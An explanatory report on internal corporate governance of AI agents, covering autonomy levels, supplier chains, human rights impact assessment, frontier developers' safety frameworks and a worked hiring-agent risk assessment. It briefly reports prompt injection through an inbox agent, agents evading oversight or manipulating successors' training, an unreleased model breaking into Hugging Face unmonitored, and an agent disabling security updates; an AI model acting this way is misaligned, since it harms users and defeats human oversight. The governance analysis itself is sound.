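# How companies govern AI agents internally: risk assessment, human rights impact assessment and evidence of effectiveness

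## AI agents, company governance and two kinds of assessment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and acting on software or the world, with limited human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. *Agentic AI and human rights* (2026), a guest article for the British technology trade association techUK, describes how developers usually connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a database, a calendar or a payment system, so that it can plan, act and try again until it reaches the goal. Companies use agents for customer support, expense claims, programming and purchasing. Companies that build or use agents govern them internally through rules about which agents may run, what each may do and who checks it, and through the assessments behind those rules.

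*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. Suppose a worker pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot and asks for a reply. The worker reads the draft before sending it, and has a chance to notice if it quotes a confidential price. If the worker instead gives an agent access to the mailbox and tells it to deal with complaints, the agent opens messages, looks up orders in the customer database, writes answers and sends them. The worker may see none of this until someone writes back. *The future of agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, also gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox, which could send credentials or confidential emails to the wrong person.

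People disagree about what counts as an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues, who catalogue widely used agents, set four tests instead of choosing a definition. First, the product must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. Second, it must pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Third, it must be able to change things, so it needs write access to a computer and a choice of tools. Fourth, it must handle vague instructions and new tasks. The fourth test suits a catalogue of general products, but it would exclude an agent that only processes expense claims, which a company still has to govern.

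The important feature of AI agents for governance is that they choose how to reach the goals their users set. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. A user might tell an agent to "deal with complaints"; the agent works out how, and it can change course as new information arrives. The company therefore cannot approve the steps in advance. Reed and colleagues think the analogy with employees, whose unpredictable conduct companies have always had to answer for, fails. An agent imitates causal reasoning and may confuse correlation with cause. Its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to spot. If a manager asks why it sent a message, it will give a plausible explanation that may be false.

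### Five levels of autonomy

Agents vary widely in how much they leave to people. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They describe five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, keeping the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

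| Level | User's role | What happens | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request | The user directs every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | The user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads the work and comes back for the user's expertise and preferences | The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
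| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only at obstacles, such as a login screen, or for consent to consequential actions | The user approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report without consulting anyone | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

A developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can operate at level 2 because its developer makes it check in with the user, and a weak one can run at level 5 on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the range of things an agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy and low agency. A company worried about its inbox agent can therefore reduce the agent's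 agency by removing its permission to send messages, or reduce its autonomy by requiring a person to approve each one.

Approval gates matter most at level 4, where they are nearly all that remains of human control. But users who have stopped paying attention will approve actions they should refuse, and an agent cannot always tell which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues also imagine a safety test which finds that a level 5 agent can earn money on its own and a level 4 agent cannot. If the level 4 agent needs only one click of approval to do the same, the two carry similar risks. This is a reason for caution about rules that infer risk from the level alone. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents that companies create for their own use, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at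 the higher ones. That seems a sensible default if someone also checks what the approver actually does.

The same role names mean different things in different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, sets Feng's scheme, which names the user's role, beside one that names the AI's role. In the second scheme, "AI as a consultant" means a system that helps only when a person calls on it, whereas Feng's consultant is a person whom a fairly independent agent calls on. The UK regulators have a third scale. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, its steps run from tool and assistant through operator and collaborator to autonomous actor, and an "operator" is an agent that handles a bounded workflow from end to end once someone has authorised it. Feng's operator is a user who does most of the work, so a policy that permits "operator-level agents"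 is unusable unless it names its scale.

The choice of scale also affects how autonomous today's agents appear. Digital Watch reports that the regulators' top two tiers were largely theoretical when their paper came out. Staufer and colleagues, using Feng's levels, placed some browser agents and some business agents at level 5 by the end of 2025. These assessments can both be right, because the regulators' upper tiers require an agent to initiate and coordinate work, while Feng's level 5 requires only that the user has no part in the task. A simple agent that runs whenever a new email arrives, without anyone's involvement, would be at Feng's level 5.

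### Who controls what

An AI agent is often the work of more than one company. One company, the model developer, trains the model. A second builds the agent product, or platform, around the model by adding standing instructions, tools, memory and permission settings. A third, the deployer, configures the product and uses it in its own work or services.

Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot. OpenAI makes the models, and HubSpot supplies templates and connections to company databases. The business customer fills in the templates and decides whether the agent's actions need approval. They do by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way customers will use their agents, and customers have no way to inspect the model. OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent is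 simpler, because one company controls both the model and the product and can see how people use it.

Knowledge divides along the same lines. According to Reed and colleagues, model developers know the limitations and typical failures of their models but not what others will use them for. The companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically able, yet they do the customising for the settings where harm occurs. The organisation that finally uses the agent understands its own work best and may never hear of a weakness that someone upstream has already found. (Reed and colleagues call the company in the middle the deployer and the last one the user. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the last one the deployer, which is now the commoner usage.)

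Commercial confidentiality is one likely reason that companies don't share what they know about an agent's risks. A company may also not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when the parts are combined. In the inbox agent example, the model is good at following written instructions, the platform lets it send attachments, and the deployer connects it to a mailbox that any stranger can write to. Each choice is ordinary, but together they allow a stranger to email the agent an instruction to forward the customer list, an attack called prompt injection. A contract can oblige a supplier to disclose a fault it knows about, but finding a fault that appears only in the assembled product requires somebody to test that product in its setting.

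Dividing responsibility for AI agents among companies is harder than dividing the work. The EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the Act, finds that large imbalances remain, and notes that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end-users who have too little practical control to do it. Some protections are also more reliable in the model itself than in every product built on it, such as stopping the model from reproducing sensitive training data. In January 2026, Singapore's government addressed the deployer's side with a voluntary-style guide for companies, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at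 Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, companies should settle who is responsible for what, both in their internal policies and with outside parties such as model developers.

Without such an agreement, each party can say that another is responsible. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) cites the case of Spain's national football league, which was fined for allegedly failing to assess data protection before biometric identification systems were installed in stadiums. The league disputed the fine, arguing that it was not responsible for processing the biometric data. The case did not involve an AI agent, but any company that buys one could make the same argument.

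Reed and colleagues use the term "recipient" for one more party, the person who experiences the AI's action but had no part in producing it. The customer whose complaint goes to a stranger did not choose the model or the platform, and may not know that an agent exists.

### Harm to the company and harm to people

A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and what the company will do about it. In business, it often covers harm to the company, such as a fraud loss, a fine or a bad headline. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) covers actual and possible harm to people. Assessors judge that harm against internationally recognised human rights and normally involve the people affected.

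The two assessments can rank the same event very differently. A payment company might use an agent to suspend accounts that look suspicious. For the company, one wrongly suspended account means a support call and perhaps an apology, so it ranks near the bottom of the risk register. For the account holder, it may mean unpaid rent. An HRIA team would assess what human rights practitioners call severity: how grave the consequences are, how many people they reach and whether anyone can put them right. The team would also check whether the agent suspends some groups more often than others. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide from an organisation that advises companies on sustainable business, says the ranking should depend on the effect on people, not on the business.

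A company can assess human rights within its ordinary risk management rather than in a separate process, provided that it considers risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as risks to itself. BSR concedes that an HRIA is more qualitative than quantitative, does not replace technical assessments and may miss risks that do not concern people. BSR carries out these assessments for companies, which is a reason to treat its account of their benefits with caution and to give its concessions more weight. BSR also notes that a "human rights assessment" can be lighter, while practitioners generally expect an "impact assessment" to go deeper and to include direct contact with the people affected.

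The standard behind this work is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles have three parts. States must protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies. Companies should respect human rights by avoiding harm to them and addressing the harm they are involved in. People who suffer harm should have access to remedy, so states must provide effective routes to it, through courts or otherwise, and companies should help to put right what they have caused or contributed to. The principles apply to every company, whatever its size or sector. They create no new obligations in international law, though national law may impose its own duties.

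To meet its responsibility, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of assessing its impacts, acting on the findings, tracking the results and reporting on them. An HRIA is one way to assess those impacts. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights confirms that companies that only buy and use AI have the same responsibility as those that develop it.

For a chain of companies, the most useful part of the United Nations text is its distinction between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through products or business relationships. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help with the remedy. A company that is only linked to the harm should still try to prevent or reduce it, using whatever influence it has over the other company, but need not provide the remedy itself. If a customer's agent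 wrongly suspends accounts, the model developer may only be linked to the harm, or it may have contributed, for instance by failing to disclose a known fault.

### Three questions about effectiveness

Assessing whether a governance measure works requires separate evidence of whether the company carried it out, whether it changed a decision, and whether it reduced harm. For example, the company with the inbox agent might adopt a rule that a person must approve every message with an attachment.

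It is easiest to establish whether the company carried out the rule. The policy document alone is weak evidence, since it records an intention. The agent's settings and the log of approval requests are stronger evidence, and an outsider's inspection of both is stronger still. For an assessment, the equivalent evidence is a dated report, the names of the participants and some sign that they examined the actual product.

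To find out whether the rule changed any decision, one would look for messages that the approver refused or corrected. For an assessment, one would compare the company's plans before and after it and look for changes such as a delayed launch, a removed permission or an abandoned agent, preferably with the reason on record. If the approver accepted every message, the agent may have made no mistakes, or the approver may have stopped reading. The company could check whether the approver is still reading by inserting a few messages that any attentive person would refuse.

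BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Governance and Management* (2025) reports that the teams responsible for human rights and for responsible AI usually have a mandate to develop assessments but seldom have the authority to impose a strategy, so they depend on persuading the research, product and sales teams. BSR does not count how often persuasion fails, but this dependence means that a finished report does not show that the product changed. The United Nations text separates assessment from acting on the findings for much the same reason, and it asks companies to make someone responsible for the second step, with a matching budget and oversight.

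Reduced harm is the hardest to show because the company would need to compare how many confidential attachments per thousand messages went to the wrong people with and without the approval rule, on similar mail and over the same period. A before-and-after count would also pick up the effects of a better model or a quieter month. Tests before release can show that a safeguard stops staged attacks, but they do not measure what happens to real customers. The company's own records will miss any harm that nobody inside noticed, which is a practical reason for the United Nations recommendation that companies track their responses with quantitative and qualitative indicators and draw on feedback from the people affected.

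## What company policies for AI agents say

Model developers, agent sellers and companies that use agents write rules about different things. A developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google sets conditions for a model that may power thousands of agents. A seller such as Salesforce reviews its products and restricts how customers may use them. A company that uses an agent has to make decisions about one agent doing one job. If that agent works in its complaints mailbox, for example, the company can't adopt its supplier's policy as its own, however detailed it is.

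### What makes a developer test a model

The developers of the most capable models each publish a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

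All three deal with the gravest harms, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. They don't cover an agent that wrongly suspends someone's bank account. Anthropic leaves harms of that size to other documents, including its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the version in force since 12 November adds controls for when the company's model, Claude, takes physical actions autonomously. It also clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance.

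Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. For each later version, staff check whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If the change could undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk, they repeat the full assessment. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which are tests built around specific threats such as a cyberattack. For each capability level it considers critical, Google sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before the critical level itself. When a model reaches the threshold, experts analyse how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if the experts judge that the model is still far from the critical level, they may adjust the alert threshold instead. Google may skip the assessment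 for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

Anthropic assesses risk mainly on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its released models and some it uses only internally. Each report describes how the models could contribute to a catastrophe, what the tests found, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. Anthropic does not fix the tests in advance because, it says, it cannot yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. It relies instead on strong arguments for safety. Its account of the science is fair, but without tests fixed in advance, outsiders have little to check Anthropic against.

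OpenAI bases its risk assessment on types of capability. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that the company includes a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. OpenAI then rates models against set thresholds, the highest of which is "Critical". In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI gave a model that rating for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. The rating was thus based on something that only an agent can do. The framework had also already led OpenAI to pause work on Astra in August, when early evidence pointed to a Critical rating.

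### Who decides on release

At Anthropic, specialists draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The board therefore normally learns of the decision after it is made, and one of the two people who make it, the chief executive, is also responsible for the company's revenue.

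Anthropic tries to balance this by giving at least 200 employees the full Risk Report, so they can see the reasoning. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of such reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

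Google does not name its decision-makers. An "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases a model that has reached one of the thresholds. For a critical level, the people in that function also consider a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to release. The framework covers governance in a single paragraph, where Google describes its structure as comprehensive, with clearly allocated responsibilities and legal, compliance and safety reviews. A Substack commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the new version as an improvement but calls this section "thin" and notes how much depends on internal judgement. The criticism is sound, because nobody outside Google could tell from the text whether the right person had approved a release.

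OpenAI's staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI employees reviews both and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

All three companies' policies let them take competitors' actions into account. When Google assesses the risk that someone will misuse a model, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected, in which case its own release adds little danger. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as the news item *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* pointed out. Anthropic may make a similar argument, but if that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk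 Report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to press for regulation. Anthropic's arrangement is the best of the three because these requirements make the argument harder to use.

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version, of September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

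Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, which Anthropic would then have to match. Both depend on information about other companies that Anthropic expects it will often lack. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

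On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its written policy may have contributed to the decision. Anthropic had activated part of the policy earlier that month, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. But the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it sees fit, and a company with no such policy could have made the same choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, groups the company's recent steps under voluntary actions towards the legislation he proposes.

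### Agents at work inside the developer

Developers use their own models as agents to write code and run experiments, often before anyone else can use them. These agents can access unreleased models, training data and the systems used to measure safety.

Google's safeguards depend on the type of danger a model poses. For models that could help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks, Google requires deployment safeguards only when it releases the model outside the company. It regards background checks and access restrictions as sufficient against misuse by its own staff. For models that might act against their operators or greatly accelerate AI research, the safeguards also apply to "high-risk internal deployments". One threshold covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot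 rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic's policy has a similar category for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals autonomously and through deception. Anthropic expects the category to apply first inside AI companies, where such a system could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if the model poses significantly greater risks of this kind, or from automating AI research, than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

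The timing is looser for internal models than for public releases. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and the model can be in use during that time. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must explain how it decided to deploy such models and whether the decision still looks reasonable. As one of its measures for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic also plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious conduct by people or AI systems.

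OpenAI's experience shows how much depends on a developer's estimate of what its model can do. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked. In summer 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

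OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on all models at least as capable as its model Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's measures under research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

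These are the most precise rules on internal agents that any of the three developers has published, but OpenAI announced them in blog posts while its framework was under revision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. A separate document published in May (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

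### Companies that sell agents

Salesforce sells business software and Agentforce, a platform customers use to build agents. Its rules cover internal reviews of what it builds and conditions on what its customers do.

Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) describes several committees. Executives from security, engineering, legal and other departments sit on an AI Trust Council, which meets every two weeks. Salesforce formed it to align and speed up decisions about AI products. A Human Rights Steering Committee meets quarterly and oversees efforts to identify and reduce the company's main human rights risks. An advisory council of outside experts, executives and frontline employees guides the Office of Ethical and Humane Use, the central team for these questions. That office makes recommendations to senior leaders, and its head meets with a board committee every quarter.

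At Salesforce, a proposed AI product or internal use goes through five steps: intake, triage, review, testing and the introduction of safeguards. *Trust in the Era of Agents*, which presents highlights of the company's 2026 report, reports more than 370 pre-deployment reviews of internal uses and more than 240 of customer-facing features in the 2026 financial year. Not all of the systems reviewed were agents. The total is more than two reviews per working day, so most were probably short, with triage used to pick out the few that needed more.

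Salesforce's highlights do not include how many of the roughly 610 proposals reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back, so it is unclear whether the process is a serious control or close to a formality. The company points to case studies in which reviews shaped its public-sector and education products, but it chose those cases itself. Its clearest refusal came in 2017, before it had agents, when it decided not to develop facial recognition after weighing accuracy, bias and privacy.

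Salesforce's conditions for customers are more specific. Customers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI feature, including an agent. They may not use Salesforce's AI services to give an individual medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional has reviewed and approved it. This requirement applies regardless of how risky the customer thinks the advice is, but the customer has to set up and staff the review. A clinic that let an agent give patients medical advice without this review would breach its contract, and the patients would have no protection until somebody noticed.

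Buyers should also check whether a safeguard in a general policy applies to agents. In the 2025 report, Salesforce lists data masking, which hides sensitive details from the language model, among the protections for its agents. But in a footnote on the same page, the company says masking is disabled for agents and available only for certain other AI features.

### Companies that use agents, and their boards

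Deployers have published less. At the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights in November 2026, Thomas Schulte of the engineering company Robert Bosch described the company's practice with new AI tools. Howitt (2026) reports in *Will Business Stop Agentic AI from Taking On a Life of Its Own?* that a person gives the command that starts a tool, and a person reviews the work at the end of each cycle.

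The protection this gives depends on the length of the cycle. If the complaints agent stops after each draft, the reviewer can catch a confidential price before the customer sees it. If a cycle is one night's work, the reviewer finds the mistake in the morning, when it may already be in 300 sent messages. Review at the end suits work that the company can still undo, such as a draft design. Payments, messages and account suspensions need a check before the agent acts. Bosch may well make that distinction, but a short account of a conference talk is weak evidence of its rules.

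Other speakers at the forum gave advice that a deployer could include in its policy. Albert Sabater Coll, who directs an observatory of AI ethics, warned that agents may generalise or subtly change the objectives people set for them, so companies should write objectives in very specific terms. A vague objective such as "reduce the complaints backlog" would permit an agent to close complaints without answering them. Coll also recommended trying a new system with and without the agent in an experimental phase, which would let a company compare the results directly. A representative of the shipping company Maersk urged companies to be open about the limitations of their tools.

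Howitt argues that executives and directors should take full ownership of introducing AI and have the skills to do so. He thinks the board should do more than assign responsibility and call for reports. He also argues against simply adding AI to a company's existing risk management, which took years to develop and may adapt too slowly. His example comes from Ross Teverson of the investment manager Federated Hermes, who asked an independent director of a company what its red lines were in using AI. The director replied that the board had never discussed the matter.

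One conversation about an unnamed company cannot show how common this is, but it does identify setting red lines for agents as a task for the board. For example, a red line might bar an agent from ever closing a customer's account without a person's consent, even if that costs the company money. The team that builds the agent is poorly placed to set such a limit, because the team's success usually depends on how much work the agent takes over.

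The larger companies only partly meet Howitt's standard. Salesforce's board committee receives quarterly updates and gives feedback. Anthropic's board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it usually learns of individual risk decisions after they are made. It must approve a Risk Report in advance only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the danger from others.

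### One agent from proposal to retirement

Suppose a company proposes an agent for its complaints mailbox. Someone should enter the agent in a register, name an owner and assign it a risk tier, which determines how much review and control it gets. The company then has to set the agent's permissions and approval gates, decide whether to release it, and decide who must act if it goes wrong. Eventually, someone has to switch the agent off and cancel its access to the mailbox and the customer database.

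Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI comes closer to covering an agent's whole life cycle than the developers' frameworks do. The government issued version 1.5 in June 2026. It advises companies to limit the risks upfront by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools and data. It also advises them to keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training they need.

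| Stage | Anthropic and Google | Salesforce | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | No register of individual agents | Standard intake for proposed uses | A separate identity for each agent |
| Owner | Anthropic has one officer for the whole policy; Google names nobody | A central office and several committees | Clear duties inside the company and towards suppliers |
| Risk tier | Capability thresholds for models | Triage | Assessment of the particular use |
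| Permissions | Possible safeguards, with no set limits for each agent | Limits on the topics and actions open to an agent | Only the tools and data that the task needs |
| Approval gates | None for individual actions | Professional approval of medical, legal and financial advice | A person's approval at significant checkpoints |
| Release | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; Google's "appropriate governance function" | Review before deployment | Testing first, then gradual release |
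| Incidents | Anthropic investigates reported breaches of its policy; Google aims to tell governments of serious unmitigated risks | A team for crisis response | Continuous monitoring |
| Shutdown | No procedure for a single agent | Not in the 2026 highlights | A way to take a faulty agent offline |

The developers' frameworks govern models, so they have gaps in the rows that matter most to a deployer. The public frameworks give customers no template for assigning an agent's owner, listing its permissions or shutting it off. Anthropic and Google presumably have internal security rules on what their agents may access, but outsiders cannot examine them.

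Retiring agents gets the least attention in these policies. Neither Anthropic nor Google describes how to withdraw an agent, cancel its credentials or decide what happens to its stored data, although these are routine tasks for a departing employee's account. An agent that nobody has retired can keep running with access to live systems after its owner has changed jobs, and a company without a register of its agents may not notice.

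Many company policies also don't address whether the people supervising agents are overloaded or inattentive. Under Singapore's framework, companies should train these supervisors and check that their oversight still works. Salesforce requires a professional's approval for some kinds of advice and Bosch relies on review after each cycle, but neither has said how many decisions one reviewer may handle in an hour or how it tests whether the reviewer is paying attention. Without such limits and tests, a company can comply fully with its approval rule even if reviewers approve decisions without properly checking them.

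### What a written policy can and cannot prove

A published policy proves that a company made a commitment on a certain date, which is useful if the commitment is exact and the company keeps the old versions. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a record of changes, which shows that five versions took effect between February and July 2026. Version 3.4 narrowed the internal audience that Anthropic promises the full Risk Report to, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive for a fast-growing company to share so widely. Because the change is public, employees and investors can judge that reason.

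Exact rules also make failures visible. Google's framework refers to "appropriate" functions and "proportionate" safeguards, which give an outsider hardly any way to identify a breach. Anthropic (2026), by contrast, lists several lapses from the first year on its policy page. It completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It responded by tracking compliance better and loosening the rules. For example, it extended the interval to six months because it said haste had lowered the quality of the tests. Loosening the rules may have been right, but a company that relaxes a rule after missing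 it will have fewer breaches to report, whether or not its models are safer.

A policy cannot prove that anyone followed it, and a company's report on itself is only slightly better evidence. Anthropic, for example, publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic completed one goal almost three months early, which was to find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic wrote the goal, built the system, ran the comparison and announced the result. However, it set the goal and the deadline in advance, which makes it harder to redefine success to fit the result.

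Even full compliance with a policy would not show that it prevents harm. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its adherence to the policy about once a year, and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right people approved every report on time without checking whether they were right about the risk. OpenAI made its important mistake before any procedure applied. It misjudged what its model could do, so nobody was watching when the model broke into Hugging Face.

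## How a company assesses the risks of an agent

Many company policies base an agent's controls on its risk, so the company has to assess that risk before it can apply the policy. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes this assessment from testing. In a risk assessment, a company considers how an agent's failures could cause harm and decides what it will accept. Testing then shows whether those failures happen, how often and under what conditions. A company needs both to know whether an agent fails more often than the company has agreed to accept.

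Consider an invented company that receives 10,000 job applications a month and wants an agent to screen them.

### Describing the agent

The assessment starts with a description of the agent. Cyber security agencies from five countries list an agent's main attributes in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026): the information it takes in, its goals, its model, its tools, its permissions and the measures its designers use to judge it. Assessors can use this list as a template for the description.

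The invented hiring agent reads each application, compares it with the job requirements, and either forwards it to a recruiter or rejects it and emails the applicant. It refers unclear cases to a recruiter, but nobody checks its rejections before they go out. It can read the applicant database, change an application's status and send email. An outside supplier provides the model. About 1,000 of the applications each month come from people with foreign qualifications.

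Assessors need to record what the agent is able to do, which may be more than anyone intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox. If the IT department sets up the hiring agent with an old administrator account, the agent may also be able to open employees' salary records. The description should include that access even if nobody expects the agent to use it.

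### Listing what could go wrong

The same guidance sorts the security risks of agents into five groups. An agent may have more access than it needs. Its design or configuration may be weak, for instance if the system checks permissions only when the agent starts. It may behave in ways nobody wanted, as when an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. Errors may spread through connected agents and tools. People may be unable to trace who or what caused an action.

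Security specialists wrote this list, and it covers little of what happens to the people who work beside an agent. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) fill part of that gap with a taxonomy of 15 categories of workplace risk. They used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if an agent helped with or took over each of 2,078 computer-based tasks described in an American database of occupations. They then added 222 recorded incidents and 11 failures from an experiment with live agents.

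The second-largest category, with 21% of the generated scenarios, is "capability erosion", or deskilling. Most of these scenarios describe workers who stop questioning and checking what the agent produces, and 97% of them arise where the agent assists a worker instead of replacing one, although companies often treat assistance as the safer choice. Having a recruiter check the hiring agent's recommendations is therefore a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a recruiter who has spent a year approving them may no longer be good at judging a foreign diploma.

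La Malfa and colleagues also include cases in which responsibility is spread so widely that workers cannot understand or contest a decision. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how this can happen when several agents approve a payment. Each does a small part of the work, the logs are in different places, and nobody can establish which step went wrong. A single agent can cause the same problem if the recruiter, the personnel department and the model's supplier each send a rejected applicant to one of the others. The assessors should therefore list "nobody can explain or reverse a rejection" as a separate risk and name a person who can explain rejections and reverse them.

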